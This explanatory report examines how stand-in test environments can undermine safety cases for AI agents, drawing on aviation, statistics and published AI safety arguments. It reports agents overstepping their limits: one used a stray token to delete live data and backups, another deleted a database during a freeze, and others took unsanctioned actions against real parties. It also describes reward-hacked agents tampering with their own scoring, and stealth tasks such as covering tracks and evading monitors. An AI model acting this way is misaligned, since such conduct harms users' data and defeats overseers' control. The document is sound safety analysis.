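# Environment-model error in safety cases for AI agents, and what banks' model-risk practice can add

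## What is a safety case, and why is an agent tested in a stand-in environment?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. AI developers took an interest from about 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety policies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) researches safety cases and quotes a Ministry of Defence standard that requires the case to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

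The last four words of that definition matter a good deal for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Whether a command does any harm depends on what the tool is connected to. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that in engineering generally, hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so it makes sense to talk about safety only in relation to an environment. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

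Evaluators often test an agent in a copy or simulation of the setting where it will work, or rely on assumptions about that setting. If the substitute differs from the real setting in a way that matters, the safety case can fail even if every test result in it is accurate.

### Claim, argument and evidence

AISI says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. For example, a company might want a coding agent to maintain its booking website. The claim might be that the agent will wrongly delete customer data in fewer than one job in a thousand. The evidence is a log of 3,000 maintenance jobs that the agent did on a copy of the website filled with invented customers, without deleting anything it should have kept. The argument is that these jobs resemble the work the agent will get, that the copy behaves like the live site, and that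 3,000 jobs without a wrongful deletion are enough to support the claimed rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse. The *measured claim* is what the test found, that the agent made no wrongful deletions in 3,000 jobs on the copy. The *useful claim* is the one the company cares about, that the agent will rarely delete anything on the live site. Getting from the measured claim to the useful one takes a further argument, typically based on a theory of why the test is informative.

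A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, for example that the same agent wiped a table at another company last month. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example that the log missed deletions made through the hosting company's own interface. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, if the copy held no passwords to live systems but the real workplace has several in old files, the 3,000 clean jobs still happened but no longer support the conclusion.

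*Defeater Cards* (2026) lists a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim as one ground for raising a defeater, meaning a doubt about the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield and Rushby advocate, a safety case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

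The stray password has a real precedent. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. It was working in a staging environment, a test version where developers try out changes before customers see them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent hit a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage, which turned out to be tied to the live database. The data and its backups were deleted within nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, puts the outage at 30 hours; the hosting company later said it had restored the data. The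 agent was doing ordinary work, not undergoing a safety test, but a safety case that treated the staging environment as sealed off from the live system would have been wrong.

### What "model" means

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that "model" has different meanings in different communities. AI developers use it to mean the AI system itself. Safety engineers use it to mean an abstract description of how something works, such as the aerodynamics of an airplane. Banks use it to mean a calculation that turns data into an estimate, such as how much a bank might lose on its loans. From here on, "the agent" means the AI system that acts, and "environment model" means whatever stands in for the real setting in a safety argument. When this report refers to a bank's models, it always says that they are the bank's.

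Environment models come in several forms. A simulator is a program or machine that imitates how the real setting responds. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from having any effect outside it. A world model is an explicit description, often mathematical or learned, of how the environment responds to actions. An environment model can also be a single written assumption, such as "nothing will change the live database during a freeze". That assumption failed in a trial of the software company Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change.

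Every environment model differs from reality in some respects, but most of the differences are harmless, such as last year's logo on the copy of the booking website. An environment-model error is a difference that changes the safety conclusion. For example, the conclusion may be false if the copy lacks the live passwords.

### Why evaluators use stand-ins

Testing an agent in its real setting can hurt people. AISI tests agents' hacking skills under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. On 28 July 2026, during a routine test of this kind, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by the agents against real people and organisations.

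Evaluators could avoid the danger by testing less and reasoning more from how the system works, as aviation largely does. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests, and they criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on test results. The criticism is fair, but reasoning from design is hard for AI because engineers have little detailed understanding of how a learned system works. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers therefore resort to black-box methods such as random testing, which give very low confidence. AI safety cases therefore rely heavily on tests, and tests for rare harms need very many trials.

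The arithmetic is short. Suppose an agent causes a particular harm with probability $p$ in each trial, and suppose the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. At the usual 95% standard, the largest $p$ compatible with a clean record is the one that gives such a record a 5% chance:

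$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, zero failures in $n$ independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. The 95% means that an agent whose true failure rate is above the bound would have no failures in all $n$ trials less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular agent is safe with 95% probability.

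In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their keyhole operations, to use the rule. They examined published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. They found that these results were compatible with a true rate of up to 4 in 1,000 operations in one series and up to 12 in 100 in another.

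For the coding agent, 3,000 clean jobs give a bound of 1 in 1,000, which is what the company's claim requires. Tests on this scale are manageable. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on networks, budgets a few hundred runs per condition to assert a damage rate below 1%. But an agent that does a thousand jobs a day and fails in 1 of every 1,000 will destroy data about once a day, so the company will want a much lower rate. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 clean trials (299,572 exactly, according to Kaur's 2026 paper *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). A much shorter test would be weak evidence, because by Kaur's calculation an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 90.5% chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure.

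At an hour per job, 300,000 trials would take a single agent 34 years. If the trials run on live systems, an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 will cause, on average, three of the harms in question. In a sandbox, the company can run thousands of trials in parallel and discard whatever the agent damages.

Even 300,000 trials is an optimistic figure, because test trials are seldom independent. Evaluators generate many of them from a few templates, and an agent that passes one variant will tend to pass the others from the same template. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics. With groups of 25 similar trials and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal count, so roughly a million trials are needed instead of 300,000. Kaur calls the correction a first-order approximation, but clustering always increases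 the number of trials needed.

Published results of zero can be harder still to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results from AI developers and found that they counted different things. OpenAI's came from repeated runs at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can be used directly as $n$ in the formula. A "0%" reported without a denominator or rounding convention does not establish that the count was zero.

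### What the 737 MAX simulator left out

A stand-in makes the trials practical but adds a new source of error. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors reported too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

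Boeing foresaw that MCAS might act when it should not, and had pilots fly that situation in an engineering flight simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined those sessions in a 2019 recommendation report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing made the simulated stabilizer move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would command. The trim wheel turned, the control column grew heavy and the nose went down. Boeing did not simulate an underlying cause because, as it told the NTSB, it was interested in the pilots' response whatever the cause.

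A false angle-of-attack reading triggers MCAS, but it also activates the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The simulator sessions included neither the stick shaker nor the alerts.

Boeing also relied on written assumptions that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement, re-trim the aircraft immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised. It used the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they agreed with FAA guidance. On this basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", one level below "hazardous" and two below "catastrophic", and that rating determined the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training. After Boeing decided to revise MCAS in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard in a simulator again, and the rating did not change.

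On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker went off during take-off, and later the automatic system commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few commands, and all 189 people on board died. Another crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous trip with the same fault, and had landed it after working through three checklists. On 10 March 2019 the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees. That crew used the switches that disconnect the electric trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and 157 people died. The pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and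 the FAA assumed they would".

The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports, and its findings do not prove that a fuller simulation would have raised the hazard rating. Bloomfield and Rushby instead emphasize Boeing's failure to deal with the likelihood and hazards of a single sensor fault. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a simulator session that began with a broken sensor would have presented the pilots with the fault and its alarms together. Nothing suggests that the simulator results were false for the condition Boeing tested. But the pilots and their alarms were part of MCAS's environment, and the environment model included far fewer alarms than the real cockpit did.

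### From the test to the real setting

More trials in the same simulator would not have helped, and Kaur gives a short general argument for why. Let $Q$ be the mix of situations in the test and $P$ the mix in deployment, and suppose the agent does harm only in some set of situations $A$. $A$ can be extremely rare under $Q$ and still make up nearly all of $P$. The agent then passes almost any number of tests and does harm on almost every real job. For the coding agent, $A$ might be "a live password is within reach", which never happens in the sandbox and may happen every day at work. Without some assumption that links $P$ to $Q$, a clean test places no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment.

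More elaborate statistical methods need the same link. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what can be guaranteed about an agent's chance of completing a dangerous task if it fails every test attempt at each stage. The guarantee holds in deployment only if, at each stage and after any history of earlier attempts, the agent is no more likely to succeed than from the evaluators' prepared starting points. The researchers call this the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it.

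There is some reason to doubt that such assumptions usually hold. The OECD notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. Still, any safety case that draws its evidence from a stand-in environment depends on the premise, stated or not, that what held in the test environment will hold in the real one.

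## Where do safety cases for AI agents rely on a model of the environment?

Safety cases seldom include an explicit premise linking the test environment to the real one, so readers have to infer it. The premise differs depending on whether the case relies on tests, training or mathematical proof. Once it is stated as a claim about the world, someone can check it, or at least look for a defeater.

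### Tests on proxy tasks

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's AI system Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addresses scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer never intended. Showing that an AI system has no such aims is very hard, so DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm even if it had them.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, divide the argument into two branches. The first is about what severe harm takes. An AI system with unintended aims would need stealth on a par with the most skilled humans, and it would also need basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge. The second branch is about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which according to DeepMind lacks at least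 one of these abilities. With $H$ for severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness, the argument runs:

$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The logic is valid, so everything depends on the two premises.

DeepMind's evidence for the second premise comes from proxy tasks, which are small artificial jobs meant to require the same skills as real scheming. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) names five tests of stealth. In "cover your tracks", the agent has to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it, and alter or delete the traces. In "classifier evasion", it has to phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor misses it. The other three are "strategic rule breaking" (which takes a long run of actions), "decision sabotage" (which involves influencing a person's decision), and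 "oversight pattern". Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the first two, which Barrett and colleagues consider the most informative. DeepMind compared the model's scores with those of human participants, but conceded that the human results were few and noisy.

Barrett and colleagues put the number of situational-awareness tests at eleven, while the Future of Life Institute puts it at seven. Nine of the eleven are variations on one puzzle, in which an agent working on a Linux computer must realise that it cannot finish its task without editing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably solve these either.

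From these failures DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm in "internal deployment", that is, in use inside the company. The conclusion needs a premise about the company as well as one about Gemini:

> Nothing in the deployment makes up for the stealth or awareness the agent lacked in the tests, and oversight during deployment is good enough that the agent would need both.

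The first half fails if the deployment gives the agent information it could not work out for itself. A deployed agent has instructions, retrieved documents, tools, permissions and often a memory that lasts between sessions. Instructions that mention how the agent is monitored give it situational awareness. The tests mostly ran for a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up in memory. The deployment can also make the agent stealthier. If the surrounding software lets it chain many steps together, each step may look innocent to a monitor even though the sequence does harm. Barrett and colleagues point out that the tests mainly examined the AI system on its own, without most of these components.

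The second half rests on an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. Barrett and colleagues answer with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The update went out through a privileged channel, and the normal controls did not catch the fault. Although the outage was an accident, it is a fair counterexample because the premise concerns how much damage can get past ordinary oversight, regardless of intent.

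DeepMind had listed several of these doubts itself. An AI system might act too fast for its overseers, reviewers might check large volumes of AI-written code less carefully than human-written code, and commercial pressure might weaken oversight further. The proxy tasks might also be too specific to predict sabotage of code or research. DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the near future, by which it meant immediate successors within four months.

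A more basic problem is that DeepMind never specified the environment. "Internal deployment" might cover a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and control of Android, Chrome and Search. Nobody can check a claim about an environment without knowing which environment it covers. Barrett and colleagues judge that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these skills on the tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in deployment. Part of that difference comes from ordinary doubts about the tests, such as whether an agent failed because it lacked persistence rather than awareness, and much of the rest comes from the unspecified environment.

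The four months ended in 2025. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had improved on its misalignment tests but was too inconsistent to reach the threshold. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness, so the company still considers both abilities when judging risk.

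### Arguments from training

Testing may not help much with an agent whose work is too difficult for people to judge. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written at AISI, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explore a different kind of evidence. They imagine that an AI company uses an agent somewhat more capable than human researchers in its own AI research. The agent could sabotage the research, for instance by inventing results. They argue that a suitable training method would make the agent honest, by which they mean that it gives correct answers.

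The method is debate. One player, the prover, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, and a second player, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. A simulated human judge settles only the small claims at the end of the chain, and training rewards the players according to the outcome. The designers want a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both sides. The safety case then needs four things to be true:

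1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither player could do noticeably better by changing its policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate does not drift above a somewhat larger figure, $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with error rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

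The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the proportion of answers and actions that are wrong. It does not limit how bad any one of them is or identify which ones are wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which a hostile and competent agent has chosen every error to do as much damage as possible. They then ask how many bad actions sabotage would take. If, for illustration, the agent takes 20,000 actions in a session and $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of bad actions is at most 20, so the case works only if sabotage needs many more than 20. The number needed depends on the setting, and training does not guarantee it.

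The proposed setting is narrow. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, let the agent run for perhaps 12 hours, get back something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. A separate "checker" debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues do not assume that the questions in deployment will match those in training. They expect a mismatch, and their remedy is to continue training during deployment. Every action goes to debate, and the agent is retrained after every $k$ steps, so a drift in its behaviour has a limited time to do damage. Over $T$ steps, they suggest, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system would be of the order of

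$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T$$

where $\rho$ is the most that any single decision can cost. Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per step, $\rho k/\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon'$. The first term is the cost of adapting to new questions, and it shrinks as the deployment goes on. The second is the cost of errors that the debates fail to correct, and it stays. Both are proportional to $\rho$, which depends on what the agent's actions are connected to. If one command can delete a company's records, more training in debate will not make $\rho$ small.

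The premise about the environment is then:

> No single action can do much damage, nothing harmful leaves the datacentre, and retraining corrects the agent before its errors add up to a disaster.

The safety case would fail if the agent escaped from the datacentre or hid malicious code in its output. Buhl and colleagues also list subtler defeaters. Continued training might make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause harm than the developers calculated. The agent might write papers that are misleading but contain no false sentences. It might interfere with the reset, which could let errors accumulate from one session to the next, or the staff might not follow the protocol.

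Continued training also does not correct a mismatch caused by human judges' systematic errors. If judges are consistently wrong about some type of question, debate will reward the wrong answers both in training and in deployment. The sketch therefore needs separate evidence that the judges' errors are small, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be among the hardest parts to supply.

They acknowledge that the argument breaks down in high-stakes settings. The PocketOS agent took nine seconds to delete the company's data. A debate held afterwards could have identified the mistake, and retraining might have prevented the next one, but the customers' records would still have been gone. Even for the sealed datacentre, they do not think current techniques can support a strong case. Among other gaps, nobody can reliably show that an agent is not avoiding successful strategies during training to keep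 them from being reinforced. The sketch is best read as a list of what such a case would need.

### Proof against a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that neither testing nor informal reasoning can give high confidence in a very capable AI system. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee, produced using a mathematical world model, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the agent, or each of its outputs, against the world model and the specification, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

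For the booking website, the world model might describe the database, the commands available to the agent and the systems that each password opens. The specification might be that no customer record disappears without a signed request. A successful verifier would then prove that if the website behaves as the world model describes, the agent will not wrongly delete a record. The proof would cover every situation that the world model allows, including ones that no tester would have thought of, which is an advantage over 3,000 clean jobs. But it would provide no evidence that the world model describes the website accurately.

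Dalrymple and colleagues are unusual in making the premise about the environment part of their definition. In plain words:

> The world model includes every effect of the agent and its environment that matters to the specification, and it is conservative where it cannot be exact.

A proof that an agent is safe can fail in practice if the world model omits a single effect. Suppose the world model for PocketOS had included the assumption that a token found in the staging environment gave access only to that environment. A verifier could have produced a valid proof that the agent was safe, and the agent could still have deleted the live data.

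Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that the world is too complicated to model adequately, especially where people and institutions are involved, and they concede much of it. They accept that engineers may be unable to write sufficiently accurate models by hand for agents that deal directly with human users or the world economy. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

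One reply is to stay with narrow domains. Engineers already write usable world models for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know or can control. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For an AI system that translates programs between languages, the world model need only describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. But their list of applications also includes an agent for medical diagnosis, where a narrow domain helps very little because the world model must still cover the human body and the factors that make it ill.

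Another reply is to make conservative assumptions about people instead of predicting what they will do. The world model can specify a set of things that a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier must then prove that the agent is safe for all of them. On the booking website, one might assume that staff could leave any password in any file. The agent would then be provably safe only if it could not use the passwords it found, or if no password could reach live data. This is good engineering, and it needs no theory of why people leave passwords in files. The drawback is that a broad set of possible behaviours rules out many useful agents, but narrowing the set may leave out something that people actually do.

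A world model can also carry an estimate of its own error. In the simplest example that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the model is wrong with probability at most $q$ at each of $n$ steps. A specification proved against the model then holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-q)^n$$

For a task of 1,000 steps, this guarantees only about 37% if $q$ is 1 in 1,000, and 99.9% if $q$ is 1 in a million. So an agent that works for long stretches needs an extremely accurate world model, and the guarantee is only as good as the evidence for $q$.

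Two further replies are more philosophical. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a proof of safety needs a more complete model than a plan does, because it has to cover every route to harm and not just one route to a goal. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Those beliefs can still be false, but reviewers can challenge them directly.

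### A bound over many candidate theories

Developers who cannot settle on one world model might use many. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to limit the probability of harm when one of a list of theories about the world is true but nobody knows which. A vote among the theories could reject the true one. Always acting on the most pessimistic forecast avoids this problem, because the true theory is on the list and so the true risk can never be higher than that forecast.

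A committee that listened to every pessimist would forbid almost everything, so Bengio and colleagues exclude members whose theories the evidence has made implausible. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$, which rises or falls as data come in. At any moment, rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Call the surviving set $K_\alpha$ and the true theory $\tau^*$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every moment and for every proposed action,

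$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in K_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory rarely lower that theory's probability by much. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. If $\alpha$ is smaller than that bound, the true theory then always stays among the survivors, so the highest forecast of harm among them is at least as high as the true theory's.

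Suppose the coding agent finds a token and considers using it. Under one theory, the token opens only the copy of the website and is harmless. Under the other, it opens the live site, and using it would destroy data with probability 90%. After some evidence, the harmless theory has a probability of 99% and the dangerous one 1%. The average forecast of harm is then 0.9%, so a guardrail (an automatic check on each proposed action) that applied a 1% limit to this average would allow the action. With $\alpha$ at 0.004, the dangerous theory stays in the set, the bound is 90%, and the guardrail blocks the action. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, the dangerous theory drops out and the guardrail allows the action. If the dangerous theory is true and had a prior of 10%, an $\alpha$ of 0.004 is small enough for the guarantee to hold at the 95% level, since it is below $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$.

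Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. The payouts depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. Over 10,000 rounds of at most 25 turns, a guardrail with $\alpha$ close to zero rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also lost most of the winnings. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. A 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below about 0.00005 here, so even in a simple simulation with a complete list of theories, it would mean giving up most of the winnings.

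The list was complete by construction, and for an agent at work it probably would not be. The premise about the environment has become:

> One of the candidate theories is true, and it began with a prior probability above some known minimum.

Without the minimum, nobody can choose a small enough $\alpha$. If no candidate is true and the data are independent draws from a fixed source, belief settles on the candidates that predict the data least badly. The method then limits the harm that these theories forecast, but the real risk may be higher. A theory could predict thousands of ordinary jobs in the sandbox almost perfectly and be quite wrong about a live token that none of those jobs touched. An agent's data are rarely independent draws from a fixed source, because what the agent sees depends on what it does. In this more general setting, if the true theory is missing from the list, its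 prior is zero and the condition becomes $\alpha < 0$. No permitted $\alpha$ satisfies this condition, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem. They suggest that future bounds might use partial theories, like people's cautious stories about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly. They leave this as an open problem, along with how to calculate the probabilities efficiently and correct for errors in the calculation.

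### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed safety since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA (2025) later said it had stopped a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed, because it expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the same capabilities soon.

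Programme director Ammann's revised thesis (*Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

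Energy grids and clinical trials are still possible applications, but the first projects are in areas where the reply about narrow domains is strongest, because a program or a chip is far easier to describe exactly than a hospital. Success there would show that AI can produce proofs quickly and at scale, but not whether anyone can write an adequate world model for an agent that works among people.

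Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is therefore also interested in monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment while a system is running. Such a monitor could catch a world model that gradually becomes inaccurate. It would be less useful against a forgotten password, which may look like any other string of characters until the agent tries it.

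## In what ways can the environment model be wrong?

An environment model can be wrong in many ways besides missing a live password in an old file, and different errors need different checks. Roboticists, who have long trained robots in simulators before using them in real rooms, already have a method for sorting such errors. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) applies this method to agents that act through software tools.

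They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $\mathcal{R}$ scores each step, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. An agent rarely sees the whole state, so Liu and colleagues also consider its observations, the part it does see.

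The test is one such process and the deployment is another. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and let $\psi$ be any measure of how well it does. The *sim-to-real gap* is then

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where $s$ stands for the simulation and $r$ for the real setting. $G$ is a single total, and it can be close to zero because two errors happen to cancel. Whoever writes the safety case therefore also needs to know where the two processes differ.

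### Observations, actions, transitions and rewards

An observation error means that the agent's input in deployment differs from its input in the test. For example, users make typing errors, paste in irrelevant text or speak through transcription software that gets their words wrong. The 737 MAX simulator had this kind of error because the pilots in it never felt the stick shaker.

Liu and colleagues' main example is language. Most tests of tool calling, in which an agent fills in a structured command and sends it to a program, use requests in English. Many programs need values in English, whatever language the user writes in. An agent that gets a request in Chinese for a hotel in Beijing might choose the right tool but enter the city's name in Chinese characters, which the program can't use. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% in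 English to 28.5% in Chinese, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

The agents' ranking also changes with the language. GPT-5 came fourth of five in English but first in Chinese, so a company with Chinese customers that relied on an English test would have picked the wrong agent. All five made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although far less text exists online in Igbo. This result fits better with Liu and colleagues' explanation that the agents understand the request but copy its wording into the command. If the agents were bad at understanding foreign languages, one would expect more errors in Igbo.

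Action errors are differences between the tools the agent has in the test and those it has in real use. Test designers usually give the agent a few clearly distinct tools, while a real workplace may have several that overlap. For example, the copy of the booking website might have one command for deleting a customer, while the live site might also have a second command with nearly the same name that deletes the customer's invoices as well.

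A transition error means that the same action has different results in the model and in the real environment. Every command works immediately on the copy, but the live site's database may time out halfway through a change or return an incomplete answer. An agent that has only seen commands succeed may then repeat the change, or continue as if it had gone through.

Rewards are also part of the environment, though less obviously. Every test has a rule for scoring what the agent did, and the rule can leave out something that people care about. Liu and colleagues give delay and cost as examples. In a safety case, the worrying omission is a type of harm. If the test on the booking website counts deleted records but not records overwritten with wrong data, an agent that ruins the database by overwriting will still get a perfect score.

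Reward errors do more damage when the evidence comes from training, because the agent learns from the score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month that spring. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including broken tasks, misconfigurations and scores that an agent could earn by cheating. Human reviewers also dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

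Anthropic trained an AI system on 80 environments that allowed cheating to find out what such flaws can do. In simulated tests, the resulting agent attacked outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. The same system before this training, and several that Anthropic has released, did not go as far. Another AI system simulated all the tools in these tests, so the finding also depends on an environment model.

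### How agents cope with faulty tools

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured all four kinds of error on the same tasks. They took 199 short tasks, each with a known correct tool call, from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways to produce 3,522 more. Each alteration copies a fault that developers had reported in real agent software or researchers had documented. They then gave the tasks to 21 AI systems.

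| Part of the environment | Example of an alteration | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Typing errors, reworded requests | Under 5 percentage points |
| Actions | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Transitions | The first tool call returns an error | About 30 points |
| Rewards | Misleading information about a tool's cost or speed | About 40 points |

Observation errors can still do harm. Zhou and colleagues altered spelling and wording but not the user's language, and in Liu and colleagues' figures, changing the language was enough to double GPT-5's error rate. The labels are also debatable. An agent learns a tool's cost by reading about it, so misleading cost information could equally count as an observation error, and the ranking would then change considerably. The classification is useful for finding possible errors, but someone still has to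 measure how much each one matters.

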